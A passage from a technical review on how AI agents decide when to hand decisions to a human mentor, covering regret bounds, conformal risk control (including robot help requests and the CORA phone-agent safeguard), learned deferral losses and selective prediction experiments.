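where Π multiplies over all the rounds. The shared risk makes the regret smaller, however dangerous it is. Say the shared risk is 0.1% per round and the agent adds another 0.01% that the mentor avoids. Over 1,000 rounds, the mentor's chance of survival is 36.8% and the agent's is 33.3%, so the regret is 0.035. Without the shared risk, the regret would be 0.095. The 2025 paper compares the logarithms of the products, which makes the shared risk cancel exactly and gives a regret of 0.1 either way.

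Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The results on unprecedented events also depend on what the mentor does. Once a mentor has taken a gamble, the theorems no longer guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

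These proofs therefore don't settle whether an agent should defer when it and the mentor face the same irreducible risk. Deferring leaves both survival chances unchanged, and the calculation doesn't include reasons such as consent and accountability.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use a benchmark that counts the risk of an action even if a mentor would have taken that action. Their agent has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero, and they measure its regret against the better of acting and abstaining on each input. If an action gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise, its expected reward is about −9. Taking it adds about 9 units to this regret, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome, but adds nothing to regret measured against a mentor who would also have taken it.

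Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. They prove that its regret is sublinear when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and they conclude that the agent should always abstain.

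## Thresholds with statistical guarantees: conformal methods

Conformal methods don't need a set of hypotheses that includes the truth or a mentor whose policy isn't too hard to learn, whereas the guarantees for irreparable mistakes need one or the other. They use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold on a score. That score can be total uncertainty, an estimate of reducible uncertainty or a number with no clear meaning, so the designer doesn't have to split the agent's uncertainty correctly to get a guarantee.

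### Robots that ask when more than one action is left

The simplest version, *conformal prediction*, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The designer collects *calibration cases*, past cases that the model didn't train on, and notes the score the model gave to the right answer in each. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of those scores. In a new case, the set contains every answer that scores at or above the threshold.

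This works if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The score of the right answer in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The right answer falls outside the set only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns such sets into a deference rule. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If the conformal set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks an action or stops the robot. If the person always answers correctly,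 the robot chooses the wrong action only when the set leaves out the right one, so 85% coverage gives a success rate of at least 85%.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks. They also wanted to be 99% sure that their result didn't depend on a lucky calibration set. With 400 scenarios, being that sure of reaching 85% requires calibrating for about 89%.

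They tested the rule on a robot in an office kitchen and on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences. They compared it with a method that treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level to match the rule's rate of correct plans.

| Task and rule | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Decisions with a request for help |
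|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, conformal set | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, probabilities at face value | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, conformal set | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, probabilities at face value | none | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. Both robots asked for help with most decisions, although many instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

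When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%. In *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), the language model looks up similar worked examples and explains which options are valid before it gives its probabilities. This sharpened the scores, so the robot asked fewer unnecessary questions for the same guarantee.

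Liang and colleagues also object to judging such robots by success and help rates alone. If a user asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, this counts as a success because the set contains the right answer, even though the robot has asked a bad question. A low help rate isn't necessarily good either, because a robot should ask when the instruction is ambiguous. They therefore count how often the robot asks about clear instructions and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking.

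*From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies the same rule to groups of language models that debate a question. The system acts if only one option remains in the prediction set and otherwise sends the question to a person. In eight subject areas, with a target of 95%, it sent a person 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer. Ordinary confidence thresholds could catch as many, but the prediction set also shows the reviewer which options remain.

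### A threshold from 99 past cases

*Conformal risk control* extends the method from missed answers to other losses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the formula. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i when the threshold is λ, where a higher λ means more caution. Let B be the largest possible loss and α the target. The designer chooses the lowest λ for which

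(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a deference rule, the loss can be 1 if the agent decides alone and gets it wrong, and 0 if it is right or hands over. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the condition becomes

(errors + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05

so the threshold can let through at most 4 errors. If the designer lines up the 99 cases from most to least confident, the agent can act on every case that comes before its fifth mistake.

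The proof starts by supposing that the designer also knows the outcome of the new case. They could then pick a threshold that keeps the average loss over all 100 cases at or below 5%. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected loss would also be at most 5%. The designer doesn't actually know the outcome, so the formula adds B, the largest possible loss, in place of the new case's loss. This can only make the threshold more cautious, which never increases the loss.

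Unlike Chow's rule, this formula requires neither a penalty for rejecting a case nor accurate probabilities. The quality of the score affects only how often the agent defers. Suppose the agent would be wrong in 12 of the 99 calibration cases.

| How the score ranks the 12 mistakes | Cases the agent decides | Cases it hands over | Mistakes as a share of all cases | Mistakes as a share of cases it decides |
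|---|---|---|---|---|
| All last | 91 | 8 | 4% | 4% |
| At random | about 37 | about 62 | 4% | 11% |
| All first | 4 | 95 | 4% | 100% |

All three scores satisfy the formula. With the worst one, the agent defers on nearly every case and is wrong in every calibration case it keeps. The guarantee still holds because it limits mistakes as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones.

### Controlling the loss on cases the agent decides

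Designers will often care more about selective risk, the average loss on the cases the agent keeps. This is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise or lower it. Suppose an agent makes 2 mistakes in its 10 most confident cases and 2 more in the next 90. It is wrong 4% of the time if it acts on all 100 cases, but 20% of the time if it acts only on the top 10. Here the stricter threshold increases the selective risk, so the last step of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the standard formula can then miss its target by almost any amount.

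Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, assigns a loss of α to an abstention, 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a right one. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate on accepted cases is at most α. The guarantee depends on *stability*, which is how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the loss. If that change is at most β on average, aiming for an average loss of α − β is enough to guarantee one of at most α.

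Angelopoulos tested this on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated β was 0.006, so the corrected rule aimed for an error rate of 9.4% instead of 10%. The correction raised accuracy on accepted images from just below 90% to slightly above it. The correction was small because the classifier's confidence ranked its mistakes reasonably well. The method estimates β by resampling the calibration data, but Angelopoulos hasn't proved that this estimate is always reliable.

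*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a fixed list of candidate thresholds if there are enough calibration cases for the length of the list.

Choosing which cases to accept can also break exchangeability, a problem Xu, Guo and Wei address in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026). If the designer sets the cut-off using only old cases, the accepted old cases may no longer be comparable with an accepted new one. They instead compute the cut-off from the inputs of all the cases, including the new one, and then calibrate only on those that pass. This requires a fresh calculation for every new case, so they also offer a faster version with a somewhat different guarantee. For a target of 5%, at least 19 calibration cases have to pass.

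A rule can also have a low selective risk because the agent decides very few cases. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore put limits on three quantities at once: the selective risk, the share of cases the agent accepts, and the value of its decisions minus a penalty for abstaining. If no threshold meets the requirements, their algorithm reports that the task is infeasible. On one image dataset, it certified acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than a standard method did, but on another the standard method did better.

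For language models that can say "I don't know", *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives bounds on how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct. Its method did better than the alternatives tested, but on average only 75% of the answers given across six datasets were correct.

### CORA and harmful actions on phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores how risky that action is on the current screen, given the user's original goal. The system executes the action if the score is below the conformal threshold. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

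On 1,075 held-out steps, CORA automatically executed 967 (89.95%). About 26 of the executed steps were harmful, which is 2.42% of all 1,075 steps and well within the 5% target.

Feng and colleagues describe a target of 1% as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides the number of harmful autonomous actions by the number of all proposed actions, including those the system stopped. If an agent executed only 20% of its proposed steps, a 5% target would allow up to a quarter of those executed steps to be harmful.

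The same issue affects comparisons between agents. On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, 4.37% of all steps under CORA were both executed and harmful. AutoGLM, a phone agent running without CORA, had a lower rate of 3.58%, but it executed only 44% of its steps, compared with 80% under CORA. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA called the Diagnostician in 0.42% of steps.

Safety also depends on what happens after the threshold stops an action. When Feng and colleagues replaced the Diagnostician with fixed rules, the rate of harmful steps rose from 4.4–5.2% to 8.4–8.6%, depending on the threshold. Both ranges are much higher than the rates for automatic execution at similar thresholds, presumably because they include stopped actions that later went ahead. The conformal guarantee covers only the actions that the agent executes automatically.

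### Limiting departures from a safe policy

CORA either allows an action or stops it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far a new policy can depart from one that is already known to be safe. The safe policy could be the mentor's own way of acting, although the paper doesn't require a mentor. If the safe policy takes action a with probability π₀(a) and the new one with probability π₁(a), the blended policy takes it with a probability proportional to

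min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a))

Suppose the safe policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new one chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. The blend chooses B 20% of the time when β is 0.5 and half the time when β is 2. When β is 8, the blend is the same as the new policy. If B breaks a safety constraint in 40% of cases and A never does, the blend breaks it 8% of the time when β is 0.5, 20% when β is 2, and 32% when β is 8.

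The agent doesn't know these rates, but it can estimate them from the safe policy's record. To predict the result of choosing B 50% of the time instead of 10%, it counts each past use of B five times as heavily. It starts with a low β, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimated loss plus an allowance for the worst case exceeds the target. If the safe policy has rarely tried an action, that allowance is large, so the agent can't suddenly start taking the action often.

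The resulting guarantee is the target plus a term that depends on how stable the choice of β is. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

They tested their methods on three tasks. In medical question answering, the system removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. In a task where an agent chose its own training data from three datasets, the method kept constraint violations to the 20% target while prediction errors fell.

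In the third task, which imitated the design of biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate limits, with target rates above 60%, gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. Such a high rate of violations may be acceptable when a violation only wastes a trial, but not when it could injure someone.

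### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these thresholds depend on new cases resembling old ones. If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the designer can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then still holds if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

Suppose a third of an assistant's 99 calibration emails came from clients and the rest from colleagues, but clients now send two thirds of its email. Each client email gets a weight of 2 and each internal email a weight of 0.5. For a new client email and a 5% target, the condition is

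(2 × client errors + 0.5 × internal errors + 2) / 101 ≤ 0.05

The threshold can now let through at most one error if all the errors are on client emails, or six if they are all on internal emails.

CORA uses similar weights, based on how often people use each app, and caps them to prevent extreme values. Weighting can't help with a kind of case that never appeared in calibration, and the designer usually has to estimate the weights. Yu and Liu don't claim that their certificate still holds after such changes.

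Sequential decisions cause a different problem because the agent's actions affect what it sees next, and small risks at each step add up over a task. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the right action had at any step. The guarantee covers the entire task, but the robot has to be cautious at every step. In the sorting test, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

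Repeated checks can also weaken a guarantee. The system in *From Debate to Decision* may stop as soon as one option remains, but its guarantee covers only a debate with a fixed number of rounds.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the assumption that cases are alike and adjust the threshold as the agent works. With λ now measuring boldness instead of caution, the update after each step is

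λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (target − loss)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, a mistake with a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095. Each step without a loss raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 good steps to undo one mistake. The average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

This works only if the agent observes its losses and has a setting cautious enough to become safe within a fixed number of steps. Handing over to the mentor can provide that setting only if the mentor is safe. The method learns from mistakes after they happen and could allow about 50 mistakes in 1,000 steps, so it can't replace the rules for agents whose mistakes are irreparable.

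### What the guarantees leave out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. An assistant could be wrong about every email from a new client and still meet a 5% target, if such emails are rare enough and it makes few other mistakes. Prinster and colleagues note that a guarantee for particular contexts needs further assumptions or looser bounds. A designer could calibrate separately for new clients, but with a 5% target the agent would have to hand over all their emails until it had at least 19 calibration cases from them.

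The formula also needs a largest possible loss, and the larger it is, the more calibration cases the agent needs. If the worst outcome loses 1,000 units and the target is an average loss of 1 unit, the agent can't act alone until it has at least 999 calibration cases, even if none of them shows any loss. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still be missing from those 999 cases about nine times out of ten, and the threshold would then reflect only the agent's ordinary mistakes.

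The threshold also does not show that the mentor would do better, because it limits only the agent's mistakes and does not account for the mentor's expected loss or any loss from asking.

The guarantee for the whole system also depends on the mentor. If the person helping the kitchen robot picked a wrong option in 10% of requests, the rate of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 81%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires people to help faithfully. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes that the most cautious action always meets the target. This assumption fails if that action is to hand over to a mentor who is wrong 10% of the time and the target is an error rate of at most 5%.

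A designer with a record of the mentor's mistakes could include them in the loss. But the total loss might then rise as the agent became more cautious, so the designer would need one of the newer methods for losses that can either rise or fall with caution.

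## Deferral policies learned from the mentor's record

Learned deferral accounts for the mentor's mistakes as well as the agent's, which a conformal threshold does not. For each past case, the designer needs the inputs the agent had, the mentor's decision and the correct answer. The designer uses these to train a *classifier*, which gives the agent's answer, and a *rejector*, which determines whether the agent or the mentor decides.

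If every mistake has a loss of 1 and asking is free, the rule T > M + c reduces to a comparison of two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, have the agent hand over a case with input x when

P(mentor is right | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

where y stands for the possible answers. Ties go to the mentor.

Suppose the assistant's record contains equal numbers of emails from clients and colleagues, all asking to move a meeting. The assistant's best guess about whether the user needs the original slot is right 70% of the time in both groups. The user is right 90% of the time about clients and 65% about colleagues, whose calendars the user rarely checks. The assistant should leave the client emails to the user and handle the others itself. Accuracy is then 80%, compared with 70% if the assistant decides everything and 77.5% if the user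 does.

The assistant's 30% error rate might come from chance in one group and ignorance in the other. The designer doesn't need to know whether it does, because the user's success rate already reflects how much of each the user can remove. In the record, the total gain from handing over, sI + kR, is 0.2 for client emails and −0.05 for the rest.

### Training with a surrogate loss

The number of mistakes that the agent and the mentor make between them is a poor training signal for a neural network. The network learns through many small changes to its weights, and a small change usually leaves every decision, and so the number of mistakes, unchanged. Searching for the best policy directly is also hard. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the classifier and the rejector each divide the inputs with a straight boundary. It proves that even when some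 such pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without the rejector, it is easy to find a perfect straight boundary if one exists.

Designers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the number of mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives each answer a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares q that add up to one. If the correct answer is y, the loss is

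−log q_y − 1[mentor right] × log q_defer

where 1[mentor right] is 1 if the mentor was right and 0 otherwise. If the mentor was wrong, training raises only the share of the correct answer. If the mentor was right, it also raises the share of "defer". In use, the agent picks the option with the largest share.

If the mentor has probability P of being right on this input, the average loss is lowest when each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + P and the share of "defer" is P divided by 1 + P. Dividing by the same number doesn't change the order, so the option with the largest share is the best decision.

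| Emails | Likelier answer | Other answer | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From clients (user right 90% of the time) | 36.8% | 15.8% | 47.4% | Hand over |
| From colleagues (user right 65% of the time) | 42.4% | 18.2% | 39.4% | Keep |

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the best policy. Mozannar and Sontag's was the first consistent loss for deferral with more than two possible answers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends it to other penalties for deferring, such as a penalty for the mentor's mistakes plus one for asking.

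An older method trains a classifier and a separate model of when the mentor is right, then compares their confidence. It is also consistent, but it has to train two networks from the same limited data. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with their loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the combined accuracy of network and expert was 70.1% with their loss and 62.3% with the older method. In a second test, the expert's answers came from crowdworkers, who were right about 95.2% of the time. Combined accuracy was 96.3% with their loss and 95.1% with the older method, so only their loss improved on the crowdworkers alone.

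### Estimating how often the mentor is right

The network's shares also give an estimate of the mentor's chance of being right, q_defer / (1 − q_defer). For client emails, this is 0.474 / 0.526, or 90%. But training does not constrain q_defer to stay below one half, and a share of 60% would give an impossible probability of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The network's estimate of the probability that the expert was right was above one for 39.4% of the test images. In their alternative, the network answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class and one more for whether the expert is right, so every estimate lies between zero and one. This reduced the average gap between the expert's estimated and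 actual accuracy from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and the network and expert together were at least as accurate as before in most comparisons. The loss function for the new method is also consistent.

An inflated estimate of the mentor's advantage does no harm if the mentor is the better choice. But a designer who wants to weigh that advantage against a fee for asking, or against stakes that vary from case to case, needs to know how large it is.

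### When the model can't learn everything

Consistency assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best policy. A small model may be unable to learn every case, and its training should then focus on the cases the mentor handles badly. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations, the expert was as accurate as possible on one of two groups, and the classifier and rejector were limited to straight boundaries. Training the two together beat training them separately by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that gave no weight to the correct answer whenever the expert was right. With the consistent loss, joint training did no better than separate training.

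Mozannar and colleagues trace such failures to the first term of the loss, which penalises the network for not learning an answer even when it is going to defer. They propose

−2 log(q_y + 1[mentor right] × q_defer)

Suppose the mentor is right, and the network gives "defer" a share of 98% and the correct answer 1%. The original loss is about 4.6, nearly all of it from the correct answer's low share. The new loss is 0.02, so the network can leave the case to the mentor and use its limited capacity on other cases.

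If some policy in a suitable restricted class makes no mistakes, minimising the new loss over that class provably finds one. The earlier losses lack this property, called *realizable consistency*. In one noisy simulation with 1,000 training cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, training with the new loss gave an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. An exact search reached 11.2%, but it takes too long on large datasets. On five datasets with real human labels, the new loss was competitive with the best earlier methods, and the human and classifier together were often more accurate than either alone.

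Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is and gave a family of losses with both properties.

A specialised classifier may be very inaccurate on the cases it normally hands over, so if the mentor doesn't reply, the agent has to act on the cases it has learned least about. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term that trains the classifier on every case, although the theorem then no longer applies.

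### Choosing among several mentors

With several mentors, the agent should compare its own chance of being right with that of the best mentor for the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) gives consistent losses for learning this comparison, using a separate "defer" option for each mentor. In the softmax version, the estimate of each mentor's chance of being right depends on the probabilities assigned to the other mentors' "defer" options, so an error in one can spread to the rest.

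Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove both kinds of consistency for several mentors, whether the classifier is trained with the rejector or is already trained and fixed. With a fixed classifier and more than two experts, the proof needs further assumptions. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls their consistency analysis of learned deferral the most general so far.

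These theorems describe the policy after perfect training, which may be hard to achieve. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show how extra mentors can disrupt training. Suppose ten identical users, each right 90% of the time, could answer the client emails. Under the softmax loss, each user's ideal share is 9% and the assistant's likelier answer has an ideal share of 7%. This gap of 2 percentage points was about 11 with one user, so a much smaller error now changes the decision. Cases that many mentors get right also have more influence on training. If six of eight mentors are right, a case counts seven times as much as in ordinary classification, although it is probably an easy one.

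One earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring mentor among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this pushes down the scores of the others, including rare specialists. They propose estimating the answer and each mentor's accuracy separately. If p_y is the classifier's probability for the correct answer and u_j the estimated chance that mentor j is right, the loss with J mentors is

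−log p_y − (λ/J) Σⱼ [tⱼ log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ)]

where tⱼ is 1 if mentor j was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how quickly the estimates of the mentors' accuracy are learned relative to the classifier. The agent then compares the largest p with the largest u.

Montreuil and colleagues also bound the extra error that imperfect training can cause. If λ/J is at least 1/4, the team's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most 2.83 times the square root of the surrogate's excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore allows at most 2.8 percentage points of extra error.

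The new method achieved a team accuracy of 91.9% on CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped, compared with 90.8% for a classifier working alone. Every other deferral method tested did worse than that classifier. The new method also had the highest team accuracy with five, ten and twenty real annotators.

This design is close to the older method of comparing separate confidence estimates. The classifier's loss no longer depends on the mentor's record, so a small model presumably cannot specialise in the cases the mentor handles poorly. That matters less for an agent built on a large model that can learn most of the task.

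### What the record has to contain

Few organisations have the kind of record this requires. Mentors usually see only the cases that someone chose to send them. If the user has only dealt with emails the assistant found difficult, the record can't show how well the user would do on easy ones. Outcomes may also be missing. For example, when the user declines to move a meeting, nobody finds out whether moving it would have been harmless.

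A designer can fill some of the gaps in the mentor's record with estimates. In their test with crowdworkers, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the 5,000 images that had human answers to predict where people make mistakes, then used its predictions for another 50,000 images. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) instead choose which cases to show the mentor, to keep the number of human answers needed as low as possible. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses mentors who have each supplied only a few examples. When some kinds of case are much rarer than others, designers can use the loss function from *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), which has a consistency guarantee.

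The agent can't learn from the record how well a mentor would handle a kind of case the record doesn't contain. The consistency results assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. On an unfamiliar input, the agent compares an extrapolation of its own performance with an extrapolation of the mentor's, and either could be wrong.

Even a familiar kind of case may have too few examples to estimate the mentor's success rate well. If the user handled 18 of 20 similar emails correctly, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so an assistant that is right 70% of the time can't be sure that deferring would help more than trivially. The optimal rule doesn't require splitting uncertainty when both success rates are known, but not knowing them is itself reducible uncertainty. A designer could add a check for unfamiliar inputs, like the one Plaut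 and colleagues use, and have the assistant defer to the mentor on those by default if the mentor is likely to do better on them.

### When the mentor or the agent changes

A policy can also go out of date even when the cases stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A policy trained on their average accuracy would defer too rarely early in the morning and too often later.

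The paper addresses this with a network that also takes in the order of the cases and whether the expert was right on recent ones. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session. With a simulated expert whose accuracy fell sharply, the model and expert together were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% under a policy that ignored time. The researchers then replayed three annotators' actual answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. With only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

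Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the pattern seen in training, but the agent gets feedback only on cases it hands over. An agent that has stopped deferring to a tired mentor therefore can't notice when the mentor recovers, so the paper suggests deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that continually updates the policy itself as experts' skills and availability change. Both approaches require a running record of experts' mistakes, which an employer could use to monitor the experts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* recommends using such records only for the deferral decision.

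Upgrading the agent can make it defer too often. If the new model is right on 92% of client emails, a policy trained with the old model will still send them to a user who is right on 90%. The fixed-classifier method of Mao and colleagues lets the designer retrain only the rejector, but the designer still needs the new model's answers on the old cases.

### Learning from a biased record

The correct answers must come from a source other than the mentor. In Mozannar and colleagues' example of chest X-rays, the correct diagnosis could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the mentor a different radiologist. An assistant's log may contain only the user's decisions. If the designer treats those decisions as correct, the user will appear to be right every time. The optimal rule then hands over every case unless there is a penalty for asking. If there is one, the agent keeps the cases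 where it can predict the user well enough, and repeats the user's mistakes in them.

Independent labels don't guarantee that the team will treat people fairly. Mozannar and Sontag simulated moderators who checked tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the older confidence method divided the work between them, the gap rose to 0.45. Mozannar and Sontag's own loss didn't reduce the gap much.

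The combination can be worse than either part alone because the rejector determines which mistakes each part makes. Mozannar and colleagues therefore constrain the whole team to have the same error rate in each group. But the constraint measures errors against the labels in the record, so if the people who supplied those labels share the mentor's bias, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still reproduce that bias.

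## Experiments with classifiers that may abstain

Learned deferral needs a record of the mentor's decisions, but most experiments on uncertainty don't involve a mentor. They test *selective prediction*, in which a classifier answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. These experiments measure how well a score identifies the cases an agent would get wrong, so they bear on T, the agent's expected loss, but not M, the mentor's expected loss.

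### From a score to a curve

The experimenter gives every test input an uncertainty score, sorts the inputs from most to least certain, and lets the classifier answer only those before a cut-off. Moving the cut-off traces a curve of selective risk against coverage.

Three uncertainty scores are common. The simplest is top-class probability, the probability of the most likely answer. Entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same top-class probability as 50%, 25% and 25%, but their entropy is 1 bit rather than 1.5. Both scores measure total uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement, usually measured as mutual information, estimates the reducible part.

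*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a typical point on such a curve. An image classifier got 708 of 10,000 test photographs wrong, an error rate of 7.08%. With entropy as the score and a threshold set to keep the error rate below 5%, it answered 84.82% of the photographs and got 2.05% of those wrong, or about 174. The other 534 mistakes were among the 1,518 photographs it rejected, so it would have been wrong on about 35% of those.

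The overall error rate would fall to about 2.5% with a mentor who got 5% of the rejected photographs wrong, but would not improve with one who got 35% of them wrong. The curve would be the same in both cases.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier gets one of five images wrong. If the score ranks the mistake last, the selective risk is zero until the fifth image and then 20%, for an average of 4%. If the score ranks the mistake first, the average is 46%. A random order gives 20%.

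### Which scores find the mistakes

Simple measures of total uncertainty have been hard to beat in recent comparisons. Gogulapati measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The rate was 92.3% for both top-class probability and entropy, and 82.2% for a score based on an image's distance from familiar examples of the predicted class. Combining the first two scores gave 92.4%, but adding the distance score lowered this to 88.1%. The experiment used one network and one set of unaltered photographs.

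*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares entropy with disagreement between copies of a small language model stored at different numerical precisions, which takes little compute to measure. The areas under the two curves, where lower is better, were almost identical at 0.341 for entropy and 0.343 for disagreement. A third score, based on the order of the answer options, did better at 0.312. On a larger model, disagreement did worse than entropy.

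Ensembles can still help by improving the forecast itself. *probly* (2026) uses total uncertainty to decide which images to reject in a benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more successful methods represented uncertainty in different mathematical forms, which suggests that how the ensemble is built matters more than how its uncertainty is expressed.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) help explain this in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compare each classifier with an ideal order that ranks every mistake last. For Gogulapati's classifier, that order would allow 92.92% coverage with no errors. Part of the gap between a classifier and this ideal can't be closed, because some outcomes are random and no score can be used to predict which of them the classifier will get wrong. Much of the rest comes from models that are too simple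 or scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

*Temperature scaling*, a popular remedy for overconfidence, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, this made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the gap, because it left the order of the cases nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and reduced the gap most.

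Temperature scaling can still be useful for a deference rule. A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the cases, so halving every estimated risk would leave it unchanged. But an agent that defers when its estimated loss exceeds 0.1 would then keep cases with a true expected loss of up to 0.2. An agent that can ask a fixed number of questions needs only to rank cases well, but one that compares the expected loss in each case with the loss from asking also needs its estimates to be the right size.

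### When the data change

Most of these tests draw the new cases from the same source as the training data. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) distinguishes two ways the source can change. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the possible answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of them. In a *semantic shift*, new kinds of object appear. The paper calls covariate shift underexplored in research on abstention.

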